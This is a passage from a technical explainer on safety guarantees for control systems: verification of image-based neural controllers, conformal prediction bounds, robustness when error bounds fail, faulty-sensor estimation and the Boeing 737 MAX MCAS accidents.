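All these guarantees depend on error bounds, which designers can obtain in several ways. The manufacturer of a simple sensor may specify a maximum error, although occasional faults such as the sonar's missed echo can cause larger ones. A neural network has no such specification, and tests at closely spaced states bound its error only if the designer assumes a limit on how quickly the error changes between them. *Formal verification* calculates limits on a network's output for every image in a precisely described set. These limits are certain, but they apply to a model of the camera rather than the camera itself. *Conformal prediction* uses errors measured with the real camera to calculate a bound that holds with a chosen probability, but only under the conditions in which the designer collected the data.

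### Verifying a controller on generated images

Nobody can write down the set of all images a real camera might take. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) therefore replaces the camera with a generator, a neural network that produces an image for any given state. The paper's example is a small aircraft with a camera on its wing, taxiing down a runway. A second network estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline from each image, and a simple rule turns these estimates into a steering angle.

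The generator was trained on 10,000 images from a flight simulator, each reduced to 8 × 16 grey pixels. Its inputs are the state and two numbers that represent differences between images taken in the same state, such as whether a centreline dash is in view. Joining the generator to the controller produces a single network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels, which is small enough to verify.

Katz and colleagues divided the possible states into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a program calculated the smallest and largest steering angles the controller could command for any state in the cell and any permitted values of the extra numbers. They then used the equations of motion to find every cell the aircraft could reach next. By repeating this step, they proved that an aircraft starting on the runway, heading within 10 degrees of straight ahead, would be near the centreline after 16 seconds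 and stay there. For some states near the edge, with the aircraft pointing outwards, they could not rule out that the aircraft would leave the runway first.

The proof covers only images the generator can produce. To check how much this leaves out, Katz and colleagues found the generated image closest to each training image. One generator they rejected could not reproduce large parts of the centreline dashes. They also cut the range of the two extra numbers by 20% because the generator produced unrealistic images at the extremes.

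Calculating the reachable states one step at a time adds states that the aircraft can't reach, and these accumulate. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) reduced this problem in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* by joining several steps into one large network. On the taxiing problem, the older method's final set was 175% larger than theirs. On a harder test they introduced, in which a car has to brake for an obstacle, their method left 38% of the starting states undecided.

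*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) settled all 10,000 cells in the greyscale version of this test, proving 6,536 safe and finding a failure in each of the other 3,464. This took 1,043 hours of computing on a high-end graphics processor. Most of the failures are probably due to the simulated car's limited braking rather than to perception. The car can slow down by at most 7.9 m/s², so no controller could stop it in time in about 31% of the tested combinations of speed and distance.

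For colour images, they built a generator whose extra inputs are physical quantities such as lighting, so the proof applies to a stated range of conditions. The generator reproduced new images better than an earlier one with 130 times as many parameters. They decided over 80% of the cells in 550 hours. But more accurate perception can be harder to verify. In about ten hours, they could verify 120 cells for a network with an average distance error of 0.38 m, but only 10 for a larger network with an error of 0.17 m.

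Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their generators on simulated images, and no theorem connects these to a real camera. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) has the same limitation. Its generator produces exactly one image per state, which makes the reachable sets up to 637 times smaller but leaves out changes in lighting or weather. The paper suggests statistically bounding the difference between the modelled and real systems in future work.

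### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction can provide statistical bounds of this kind. Suppose a designer fits the cart with a camera and uses an accurate laser to record its true position during tests. The most common version, *split conformal prediction*, has four steps:

1. Set aside $n$ images that played no part in training the network. These are the calibration data.
2. Give each image a score that measures how wrong the network is, here the size of its perception error.
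3. Choose an acceptable failure probability $\alpha$ and calculate $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Sort the scores and use the $k$-th smallest as the error bound $q$. If $k$ is greater than $n$, the bound is infinite.

The error on a new image then satisfies

$$P(\text{new error} \le q) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

With 99 images and $\alpha = 5\%$, for example, $k$ is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 0.2 m, the next error will be at most 0.2 m with at least 95% probability.

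The proof requires *exchangeability*, which means that reordering the calibration and new data together would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from the same distribution are always exchangeable. If the data are exchangeable, the new error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, and 95 of those ranks put it within the bound. This argument works for any network and any distribution of errors.

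### From one reading to a whole run

If a 95% bound applies to each reading separately, the chance that 40 independent readings all stay within it is only 13%.

One solution, which *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) describes, uses the *union bound*. The chance that at least one step fails is never more than the sum of the chances for each step, whether or not the errors are independent. To keep the total below 5% over 40 steps, a designer can therefore allow 0.125% per step. But the bound is finite only if $k \le n$, which requires

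$$(n+1)\alpha \ge 1, \qquad\text{or}\qquad n \ge \frac{1}{0.00125} - 1 = 799.$$

The bound is infinite with 798 calibration points, and with 799 it is the largest error in the data. If the errors at different steps have different distributions, the designer needs 799 test runs to get 799 errors for each step.

*Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) scores each run by its largest estimation error, so the allowed failure probability doesn't have to be split across the run. A 5% failure probability for the whole run then requires only 19 calibration runs, although with so few the error bound may be much larger than necessary. The method allows errors within a run to depend on each other and on the state, but the designer must know the true states during calibration and use the same controller afterwards.

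The same approach can bound model error. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) calibrates the prediction errors of a learned model to obtain sets that contain the whole trajectory with high probability, without assuming any limit on the noise. These sets were smaller than those from a worst-case method given the true noise limit.

### What an average can hide

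The probability in the conformal guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new readings. A designer has only one calibration set, and if its errors happen to be unusually small, the bound will be too low. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) gives a Beta distribution for the true success rate with a particular calibration set. Its parameters are $n+1-l$ and $l$, where $l$ is $(n+1)\alpha$ rounded down.

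With 799 calibration points and $\alpha = 0.125\%$, the true failure rate exceeds 0.125% for about 37% of calibration sets and exceeds 0.25% for about 14%. To be 95% confident that the failure rate at a given step is at most 0.125%, the designer would need 2,396 points.

The guarantee is also an average over situations. Suppose a camera takes 90% of its readings near the centre of its view, where the bound holds 99% of the time, and 10% near the edge, where it holds only 59% of the time. The bound holds for 95% of readings overall, but a robot that relies on readings near the edge will have errors larger than the bound 41% of the time.

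*Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) addresses this problem for robots that follow a leader by camera, where camera errors increase sharply near the edge of the view. It divides the calibration data into categories and calculates a separate error bound for each. The bound then holds with the chosen probability within every category, and the robot can move more freely where perception is good. But each category needs its own data, so ten categories with 799 points each need 7,990 points in total. The guarantee is also still an average within each category, and finite data can't extend it to every individual state without further assumptions, such as smoothness.

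### A new controller changes the data

A controller built with a calibrated bound may take the system to states different from those in the calibration data, so the new errors are no longer exchangeable with that data and the bound can fail. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, give an example in which a calibrated bound turns a safe system into one that fails every time.

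The system has a single position $x$ that must not fall below 0. Its model predicts a velocity equal to the command $u$, but the true velocity is $-(1+x)u$, so commands move the system in the opposite direction to the one predicted. During calibration, the controller always commands −0.3. The model predicts motion towards the limit, but the system moves away from it, so every run is safe.

Over two-second runs, the 90% bound on the model error is 1.34. The designer then builds a barrier-function controller with a safety margin of 1.34. To stay clear of the limit, the controller issues commands between 0.84 and 1.34 in the direction that is safe according to the model. These commands drive the system past the limit in every run. The model error grows with the size of the command, so it also exceeds the 1.34 bound in every run.

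Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues avoid such jumps by updating the controller in stages. Let $r$ be the current safety margin. They run the current controller many times, score each run by its largest model error and calculate a conformal bound $q$. The next margin must then satisfy

$$r_{\text{next}} \ge q + \kappa\,|r_{\text{next}} - r|.$$

The last term allows for the shift in the data. The constant $\kappa$ limits how much the largest model error in a run can change when the margin changes by one unit. If $q$ is below $r$ and $\kappa$ is below 1, the smallest solution is $(q+\kappa r)/(1+\kappa)$. For example, if the current margin $r$ is 2, the measured bound $q$ is 1 and $\kappa = 0.3$, the next margin is 1.23 instead of 1.

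They proved that, with a chosen confidence over the calibration runs, the next controller keeps the system safe for a full run with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The proof assumes that the distribution of starting states stays the same and that some permitted action always satisfies the barrier condition with the new margin. It also assumes that the controller knows the state exactly, so the guarantee covers model error but not perception error.

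The value of $\kappa$ is the hardest assumption to check. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive it from limits on how quickly the controller, the model and the true system respond to changes. Because the true system is unknown, the designer must assume its limit or estimate it from data, so the method replaces an assumed error bound with an assumed smoothness bound. In their formula, $\kappa$ also grows exponentially with the length of a run, but the proof that the margins converge requires $\kappa$ to be below 1/3.

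They tested the method on a simulated robot that had to get through a maze of 17 round obstacles. At each stage they used 200 runs for calibration and 500 for testing, with a target of 90% and $\kappa = 0.3$.

| Method | Runs in which the error bound held | Runs without a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate at each stage, with a shift budget | 99.8% | 100% |
| Recalibrate at each stage, without a shift budget | 87.2% | 100% |
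| Calibrate once | 66.8% | 100% |

The maze test confirms that changing the controller can invalidate a bound, but the failures did no harm. The first method's 99.8% is well above the target, probably in part because its guarantee must hold with 95% confidence for the particular calibration set. With 200 runs, this means using the 198th smallest error, whereas ordinary split conformal prediction would use the 181st. In another test, which involved balancing a pendulum, calibrating once was enough.

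### Surroundings that react or change

A new controller can also change how others behave. If a car plans a faster route past a pedestrian, the pedestrian may walk differently, and data collected around a slower car would then no longer apply. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) developed the staged updates for this problem. The score is the largest distance between the pedestrian's predicted and actual positions during a run. The car stays at least the calibrated distance, plus a fixed gap, from the predicted path.

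The guarantee has the same form as in the 2026 paper, provided the planner can find a plan. The designer needs a distance that is safe for the first controller, and a very large distance often works. The designer also needs a limit on how strongly the pedestrian's movements depend on the car's.

In a simulation with 1,000 runs per stage, the predictor, by design, did not model the pedestrian's tendency to move away from the car. With the shift budget, the calibrated distance settled near 0.78 and met the 90% target throughout. Two methods that never recalibrated used a distance of about 0.54, which almost never covered the pedestrian's whole path. Recalibrating without a shift budget also failed almost completely in the early stages but recovered once the distance stopped changing.

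Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also simulated a drone flying among five others. The calibrated distance fell from 8 m to about 1 m in five updates and covered the other drones' paths in more than 90% of runs. No method caused a collision, which they attribute to the other drones' own learned collision avoidance. This test used $\kappa = 0.6$, so the convergence proof does not apply. They calibrated a separate distance for each of the five drones and used the largest. That guarantees 90% coverage for each drone separately, but only 50% for all five at once, because the 10% of runs that fail could be different for each drone. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies a similar correction to groups of agents that update their safety margins.

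The surroundings may also change independently of the agent, as when traffic gets heavier. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume that the agent can observe a quantity that describes the change, such as traffic density. They train a generative model to produce realistic prediction errors for any value of this quantity. The agent then generates errors for the conditions it observes, calculates a conformal bound from them and adds a correction for differences between generated and real errors.

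The agent avoids collisions with the chosen probability if its planner finds a plan at every step and the correction is large enough. But Rahaman and colleagues point out that knowing how large it must be requires some information about the new conditions. They estimate the size from a small amount of data collected there or, if none exists, from the most similar conditions they have seen.

Rahaman and colleagues tested the method in ten simulated traffic environments, five of which they had not used to train the generative model. With the correction, the bounds met the 90% target in all ten and the car had almost no collisions. Bounds from a single fixed environment led to frequent collisions when the car planned its whole route in advance, and uncorrected bounds from generated errors also led to some. Replanning at every step prevented many of these collisions even when the bounds failed.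 Generating 500 to 1,000 errors and planning took less than half a second per step, which might still be too slow because the simulated car's time step was an eighth of a second. They leave changes caused by the agent's own behaviour to future work.

### Testing the finished system

A designer can also freeze the controller and test the complete system on new trials. Tabbara and colleagues did this for a simulated car that overtakes another vehicle while avoiding oncoming traffic. A learned safety policy takes over when the ordinary controller's next action is unsafe according to a learned estimate. Conformal prediction adds a margin to the estimate to allow for overconfidence.

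A larger margin did not always make the car safer. The ordinary controller alone failed in 46% of 50 runs. Of five separately trained safety policies, the one with the largest margin failed in 22% and the one with the smallest in 2%. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that a large margin makes the safety policy take over too early, in states that were rare in its training.

They therefore run the final system from $N$ new starting states and count the failures $k$. The probability that another run will be safe follows a Beta distribution with parameters $N-k$ and $k+1$. A combination of all five policies failed in two of 50 runs, which gives 95% confidence that at least 88% of future runs will be safe. If there are no failures, 59 runs are enough for 95% confidence in a success rate of at least 95%, but the same confidence in a 99.9% success rate requires 2,995 runs. These trials don't require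 an error bound, because they test perception, model and controller together.

The starting states must come from the same distribution as in real use, and the result is again an average. If one run in 1,000 starts in a tunnel where the camera never works, there is a 94% chance that 59 trials include no such run. Any change to the controller requires new trials, and so does choosing the best of several controllers by their trial results. The result also doesn't hold against an adversary that picks the worst conditions instead of drawing them at random. Testing on real roads means accepting the crashes that occur, and a guarantee from simulator trials applies only to the simulated car.

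## What happens when the assumed error bound is false?

If an error exceeds its assumed bound, the guarantee no longer applies. The consequences depend on the system and the kind of error. A cart may pass its limit by a few centimetres if its sensor is slightly worse than the designer assumed. A controller with an incomplete model may work well for hours and then become unstable. A constant sensor offset may cause the cart to pass its limit without any reading looking wrong.

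### Errors slightly above the bound

Suppose the cart's sensor can be off by 0.4 m instead of the assumed 0.2 m. With the gains of 0.5 and −0.5, any increase in the sensor's maximum error widens the tube by the same amount on each side, so the true tube extends 0.8 m on either side of the plan instead of 0.6 m. The planner still aims for 9.4 m, so the cart can reach 10.2 m, 0.2 m past its limit. This happens only if the sensor keeps reading 0.4 m short while the wheels keep rolling 0.1 m too far. A single reading that is 0.4 m short instead of 0.2 m adds at most 5 cm. If the sensor later returns to its assumed bound, the extra deviation shrinks to about 2 mm within ten steps.

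*Input-to-state stability* (ISS) is the general name for this gradual loss of accuracy. Mironchenko and Prieur (2019), in *Input-to-state stability of infinite-dimensional systems*, credit the idea to Eduardo Sontag and explain that it covers the effects of both the starting state and outside disturbances. If $s_k$ is the deviation from the plan and $v_i$ the error at step $i$, a system is input-to-state stable when

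$$|s_k| \le \beta(|s_0|, k) + \gamma\big(\max_{i<k}|v_i|\big).$$

The term $\beta$ limits the effect of the starting deviation and shrinks to zero over time. The function $\gamma$ is zero when there are no errors and increases with their size. Once the effect of the start has faded, the cart's deviation is at most four times the largest wheel error plus the largest sensor error. Unlike a tube, which covers one chosen set of errors, this inequality holds for errors of any size, so a designer can use it to calculate how large the deviation could become if the assumed error bound is too low.

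To prove that a system has this property, an engineer looks for an *ISS-Lyapunov function*, a measure of the deviation that decreases whenever the deviation is large compared with the error. If the cart knows its position exactly, its deviation follows $s_{k+1} = 0.5s_k + w_k$, so $|s|$ works because it decreases whenever it exceeds $2|w|$. According to a theorem in *Data-driven input-to-state stabilization* (2024), a system is input-to-state stable if and only if such a function exists. According to another result in the same paper, if some smooth feedback can stabilise a system, there is also a smooth feedback that makes it input-to-state stable against errors added to the command. This result does not cover errors in the readings, which a nonlinear controller may amplify before they reach the command.

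The harm is proportional to the excess only if the system is linear, and the cart is linear only while its motor can carry out every command. The cart can move 1 m per step, and the designer reserved 0.2 m of that for corrections, so the plan may use up to 0.8 m. With sensor errors of 0.4 m, corrections can reach 0.3 m, so the controller may command a movement of 1.1 m, which the motor cannot carry out.

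Errors that multiply the state can also make a system unstable once they pass a threshold. If $x_{k+1} = (0.5 + v_k)x_k$, the state shrinks to zero as long as $|v_k|$ stays below 0.4, but a constant error of 0.6 makes it grow by 10% per step. Doyle's example similarly becomes unstable when the actuator is 1% too strong.

### A model that leaves something out

*Adaptive controllers* adjust their own gains while they run, so they need less advance knowledge of the system. In the 1970s, control theorists proved that several such controllers are stable in an "ideal case". The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) lists the assumptions of this case, which include a limit on the complexity of the system's equations. It also cites examples from 1979 to 1983 in which unmodelled dynamics or particular disturbances made adaptive controllers unstable. The best-known counterexample is by Charles Rohrs,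 Lena Valavani, Michael Athans and Gunter Stein, who published the full version in 1985.

Their controller assumes that the output $y$ follows $\dot y = -y + 2u$. It should make $y$ behave like the output $y_m$ of an ideal system, $\dot y_m = -3y_m + 3r$, where $r$ is the target. The command is $u = k_r r - k_y y$, and the correct gains are $k_y = 1$ and $k_r = 1.5$. The controller does not know these values, so it adjusts both gains according to the error $e = y - y_m$:

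$$\dot k_y = g\,e\,y, \qquad \dot k_r = -g\,e\,r.$$

Here $g$ sets the speed of adaptation. The stability proof combines the error and the distance of the gains from their correct values into one quantity:

$$V = e^2 + \tfrac{2}{g}\big[(k_y - 1)^2 + (k_r - 1.5)^2\big], \qquad \dot V = -6e^2.$$

Since $V$ never increases, neither the error nor the gains can grow without limit.

The true system in the counterexample also has a fast lag between the command and its effect. At low frequencies the lag is barely noticeable. It changes the size of an oscillation at 1 radian per second by less than 1% and delays it by about 0.13 seconds. But with fixed gains, the complete loop now moves as a combination of terms $e^{st}$, where

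$$s^3 + 31s^2 + 259s + 229 + 458k_y = 0.$$

This loop is stable only if $k_y$ is below 17.03. The simplified model has no upper limit on $k_y$, so nothing in the adaptation rule stops the gain from passing 17.03.

A small sensor offset can drive the gain $k_y$ high enough to make the system unstable. If the target is zero, $y_m$ is zero too, so $e = y$ and $\dot k_y = g\,y^2$, which means the gain can only increase. With $g = 1$ and a constant sensor offset of 0.5, the gain takes about eight hours to climb from 1 to 17.03. During that time the measured error falls from 0.17 to 0.014, so the controller appears to be improving. Then the output starts to oscillate about 2.6 times per second, and the oscillations grow.

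Rohrs and colleagues found that target signals oscillating at certain frequencies and output disturbances at any frequency could also drive the gain up. Parts of the adaptive loop have infinite gain in the small-gain theorem's sense, so the theorem can't guarantee stability when there are any unmodelled dynamics, however small.

Control theorists responded by analysing the original designs more closely and modifying the adaptation rules. One modification, a *dead zone*, stops adaptation when the error is small enough to be noise. Another, *leakage*, constantly pulls the gains towards zero. In the example, a leakage term of $-0.01k_y$ makes the gain settle at about 1.5, but leakage also pulls the gains away from their correct values when nothing is wrong. *Projection* keeps the gains within a chosen range, for instance by capping $k_y$ at 10.

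*Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) describes most of the replies from the 1980s and 1990s as qualitative or local, and many of them required the target signal to vary enough. The paper proves that projection keeps every signal bounded, whatever the target signal, for a class of unmodelled dynamics that includes the counterexample. Choosing a safe range for the projection still requires some knowledge of what the model leaves out. A dead zone also works only if the designer knows roughly how large the disturbances are.

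Proving that some robustness exists may also be of little practical use. *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification* (2021) notes that Cusumano and Poolla had solved the general problem of designing finite-gain adaptive controllers by 1988. But their bound on the gain grows so fast with parameter uncertainty that it guarantees only negligible robustness.

The same difficulty affects learned models. *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019) compares unmodelled dynamics with data that a machine-learning system did not see in training. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) considers an adaptive controller whose model misses a term $\eta_t$ of limited size:

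$$|\eta_t| \le \delta\,(1 + \|Y_t\| + \|U_t\|),$$

where $Y_t$ and $U_t$ contain recent outputs and commands. The system remains stable if $\delta$ is no larger than a threshold $\delta_0$. If the model is a neural network, a larger network may reduce $\delta$, but it may also react more sharply to its inputs, which lowers $\delta_0$. Halving the model error therefore doesn't help if the threshold falls by more than half. The paper leaves it to future work to calculate how the threshold depends on the network's design.

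### An offset that leaves no trace

Suppose the cart's sensor always reads 0.5 m short, although the designer assumed errors of at most 0.2 m. The cart can then end up 0.9 m ahead of its plan, at 10.3 m, where the sensor reads 9.8 m and the state estimate is 9.6 m. Both values are the same as in the worst case within the assumed bounds, when the cart stops at exactly 10.0 m.

No analysis of the readings can reveal this offset. If the true positions are $x_k$, a second cart at $x_k - 0.5$ with the same commands, the same wheel errors and a perfect sensor would produce identical readings at every step, and it would satisfy all the assumptions. The set of possible positions therefore never becomes empty, even though the true position may lie outside it.

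This argument requires that the offset be present from the start and that the initial set of possible positions include the second cart's. If the cart starts from a dock whose position is known to within 0.1 m, the first reading exposes the offset, because the sensor's error would have to be at least 0.4 m, which exceeds the assumed bound. A sudden fault may also be detectable. If all errors have been zero so far and the sensor's error then jumps by more than 0.5 m, no position is consistent with all the readings and the assumed bound.

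A slow drift can be worse than a constant offset. Suppose the wheels slip by at most 5 cm per step, but the designer assumed up to 10 cm. The sensor's error can then grow undetected by 5 cm per step, because the agent can attribute each change to the wheels. After 20 steps the sensor can be off by a metre while its readings still fit the assumed bounds. The overly cautious bound on model error thus allows perception error to grow without limit. A tighter bound on wheel slip would leave less room for drift, but the agent needs independent information about its position to rule drift out.

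### How many faulty sensors can an agent tolerate?

A second position sensor would reveal many offsets. Two sensors that are each accurate to 0.2 m can't differ by more than 0.4 m, so a larger difference means at least one is faulty. If one sensor reads 0.5 m short, the difference exceeds 0.4 m unless the other also reads at least 0.1 m short. But the difference alone doesn't show which sensor is wrong.

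Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, worked out exactly when an agent can recover the true state despite faulty sensors. In their model, an attacker controls up to $q$ of the $p$ sensors and can change those readings by any amount at any time. The attacker can't switch to other sensors later, but the agent doesn't know which ones are affected. The remaining sensors are exact, and the agent knows how the state changes. From $T$ readings per sensor, it can always recover the state if and only if

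$$\big|\operatorname{supp}(Cz) \cup \operatorname{supp}(CAz) \cup \dots \cup \operatorname{supp}(CA^{T-1}z)\big| > 2q \quad\text{for every } z \neq 0.$$

Here $z$ is the difference between two possible starting states, and $\operatorname{supp}$ gives the set of sensors that difference affects. In words, any two starting states must produce different readings on more than $2q$ sensors.

Suppose two states $a$ and $b$ differ on only $2q$ sensors, and that $q$ of these report the readings for $a$ while the other $q$ report the readings for $b$. The true state could be $a$ with the second group corrupted, or $b$ with the first group corrupted, and the agent can't tell which. If the two states differ on more than $2q$ sensors, the agent can rule out at least one of them, because it would require more than the assumed maximum of $q$ corrupted sensors.

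An agent can therefore never tolerate faults in half or more of its sensors. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (Shoukry and Tabuada, 2013) expresses the same condition as a requirement that the state remain *observable* after any $2q$ sensors are removed, meaning that the agent can still work out the state from exact readings of the remaining sensors.

Both the number of sensors and what they measure matter. Suppose a cart rolls freely at a constant speed, so its state consists of its position and speed.

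| Sensors on the rolling cart | Fewest sensors on which two states differ | Faulty sensors it can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 position | 2 | 0 |
| 3 position | 3 | 1 |
| 2 position, 1 speed | 2 | 0 |
| 3 position, 2 speed | 3 | 1 |
| 5 position | 5 | 2 |

A speed sensor does not help detect a constant position offset, because two carts half a metre apart can have the same speed. Fawzi and colleagues proved that "almost all" systems can tolerate the largest number of faults possible for their number of sensors, but "almost all" allows exceptions when some quantity is exactly zero. Such zeros are common in engineered systems, and here the effect of position on the speed reading is exactly zero.

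Feedback can remove this exception. Fawzi and colleagues consider a local controller with a secure connection to the sensors and a remote monitor that receives the sensor readings over a vulnerable network. If the controller steers the rolling cart towards a fixed point, the cart's later speed depends on its position, so the speed readings contain information about position. With two position sensors and one speed sensor, the monitor can then tolerate one corrupted sensor.

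The best way to recover the state is to find the smallest group of faulty sensors that could explain the readings, but this is NP-hard in general. Fawzi and colleagues therefore also studied an easier calculation, which minimises the total size of the differences between the state and the readings but may tolerate fewer faults. When several sensors each measure the same position once, this calculation gives the median. If three sensors read 9.3, 9.8 and 9.8 m, the median is 9.8 m, whereas the average is 9.63 m.

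The median also works when the good sensors have small errors. With three position sensors, at most one of them faulty, the median always lies between two good readings or equals one of them. If the good sensors are accurate to 0.2 m, so is the median, and the cart's original tube of 0.6 m is valid again. For general linear systems with noise, *Attack-Resilient H2, H-infinity, and L1 State Estimator* (2018) proves that an agent can keep its estimation error bounded only if the system remains *detectable* after losing any $2q$ sensors, meaning that any deviation the remaining sensors can't reveal dies out by itself. The paper also gives an estimator that keeps the error bounded under this condition.

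All these results assume a limit on how many sensors are faulty at once, so they no longer apply if a single cause makes most of the sensors faulty. Three cameras may get muddy on the same road, and three neural networks trained on the same images may misread the same scene. If all three of the cart's sensors read 0.5 m short, their median is also 0.5 m short.

### The Boeing 737 MAX accidents

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft, a Boeing 737 MAX, had an automatic function called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. MCAS operated only in manual flight, with the flaps up and a high *angle of attack* (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). The aircraft had a sensor for this angle on each side, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight.

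*Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (KNKT, 2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee, found that the left sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right one throughout the flight, at one point showing 18 degrees when the right one showed −3. A repair company had most likely miscalibrated the left sensor before the airline installed it. MCAS was using that sensor. Pushing the nose down lowered the true angle, but the reading stayed about 21 degrees too high. The pilots could interrupt MCAS by adjusting the stabiliser with a switch, but it could activate again five seconds after they released it. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the crash.

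The sensor's error was similar to the cart's constant offset, but here a second sensor could have exposed it. The flight recorder registered the disagreement between the two sensors during the take-off run, but the pilots received no direct warning because Boeing had not correctly enabled the alert for it.

Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted activation within three seconds and then restore the stabiliser's position. Boeing therefore classified the failure as "major" rather than "hazardous", so the rules did not require a second sensor or a detailed failure analysis. Boeing had tested a stabiliser movement of 0.6 degrees in a simulator, but a later change allowed up to 2.5 degrees per activation. Boeing had not tested repeated activations, and KNKT calculated that two full activations without correction could move the stabiliser to its nose-down limit.

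On the accident flight, the captain pulled back on the controls within two seconds of the first MCAS activation, but he used the stabiliser switch only after about ten seconds. The crew also had several other warnings to attend to, and their manuals did not describe MCAS. A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor the day before. They took 3 minutes and 40 seconds, and 12 activations, to find that switching off the stabiliser's electric motor solved the problem, and they landed safely.

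Sensor failures of this kind are rare. Boeing reported 25 false stall warnings, mostly from faulty angle-of-attack sensors, in more than 240 million flight hours on its 737s. At that rate, about one per ten million hours, a fleet of 5,000 aircraft that each fly 2,000 hours a year would still have about one false warning a year.

On 10 March 2019, another 737 MAX crashed after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* quotes the Ethiopian investigators' conclusion that the most probable cause was repeated MCAS activation due to a wrong angle-of-attack reading, and adds that the US National Transportation Safety Board contested the final report. Shortly after take-off, the left sensor's reading jumped from about 36 to 74.5 degrees in three-quarters of a second, while the right sensor showed about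 15. A check on how fast the angle can plausibly change might have caught that jump with a single sensor, but it would not have caught the constant error on the Lion Air flight.

Boeing then redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors, as Flightradar24's *Indonesian investigators release final Lion Air 610 crash report* describes. The new version activates only if they agree. A disagreement doesn't show which sensor is wrong, but MCAS can stay off because the pilots can fly the aircraft without it. An agent that can't safely switch off would need a third sensor. If both sensors have the same fault, they still agree, and MCAS may activate wrongly. Boeing therefore limited MCAS to one activation in response to a wrong reading, and restricted its strength so that pilots can always override it by pulling back on the control column.

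## Do these methods work inside a learned world model?

Tube methods need a model of how the state changes. Engineers usually write that model as equations, but nobody has useful equations for an open bag of sweets or a sagging rope. A robot can instead learn a *world model* from recorded images and actions, and use it to predict how its surroundings will respond. Safety filters and tube MPC run inside such models, and in tests they have prevented many accidents. But the proofs apply to the vectors that encode the model's images, so they don't show that the rope itself stays clear of an obstacle.

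### Encoder, latent state and learned dynamics

A world model has two main parts. Its *encoder* is a neural network that compresses an observation $o_k$ into a vector $z_k$, the *latent state*. Its *learned dynamics* $f$ is another network, which predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action:

$$z_k = \text{enc}(o_k), \qquad \hat z_{k+1} = f(z_k, u_k).$$

Applying $f$ repeatedly to its own output gives a *rollout*, a predicted future for a sequence of actions. The robot can compare many rollouts before it moves. A single image doesn't show how fast anything is moving, so the latent state often includes information from earlier images.

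Training requires recorded images and actions, but no measurements of the true state. Some models also learn to reconstruct the image from the latent state. Others learn only to predict the next latent state, and they could do this perfectly but uselessly by encoding every image as the same vector. Designers add a term to the objective to prevent this, but the encoder may still drop something important. Model error in latent space is the difference between the predicted vector and the encoding of the next image, so it doesn't include anything missing from both.

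### How prediction errors add up

Suppose each prediction is off by at most $\varepsilon$ when it starts from the correct latent state. Suppose also that the dynamics stretch differences by at most a factor $L$, so two latent states a distance $d$ apart are at most $Ld$ apart after the same action. If $d_k$ is the distance between the imagined and the actual latent state after $k$ steps, then

$$d_{k+1} \le L d_k + \varepsilon, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d_k \le \varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{k-1}).$$

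The table shows this bound for an error of 0.01 per step.

| Stretch per step, $L$ | After 5 steps | After 20 steps | After 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.034 | 0.049 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 1.2 | 0.074 | 1.9 | 73 |

At $L = 1.2$, the first error alone can grow to 0.32 by step 20. The total reaches 1.9 only if every error pushes in the same direction and the dynamics amplify errors by the full factor of 1.2 at every step, but a proof has to cover that case.

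Feedback can make errors shrink even when the dynamics alone would make them grow. If the latent state follows $z_{k+1} = 1.2z_k + u_k + e_k$ and the controller subtracts 0.4 times the deviation from the plan, the deviation shrinks by a factor of 0.8 per step. The 20-step bound falls from 1.9 to less than 0.05. The robot needs a new image at each step to measure the deviation, so this correction is unavailable in a rollout without new images. A planner can still include future corrections when it calculates a tube, as long as the actions can influence the direction in which the error grows.

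Training can also reduce the accumulated error. Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, trained their dynamics network on five-step rollouts, so it had to predict from its own earlier, imperfect predictions. A simulated two-jointed arm then reached its goal in 84% of runs, compared with 25% after single-step training.

### Filters that look for inevitable failures

A camera can easily show that sweets have spilled, but by then it is too late to act. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* works backwards from such failures to the states in which they have become inevitable. Let $\ell(z)$ be a learned score that is negative when the latent state shows a failure. The value of a latent state is then

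$$V(z) = \min\big\{\ell(z),\ \max_u V(f(z,u))\big\}.$$

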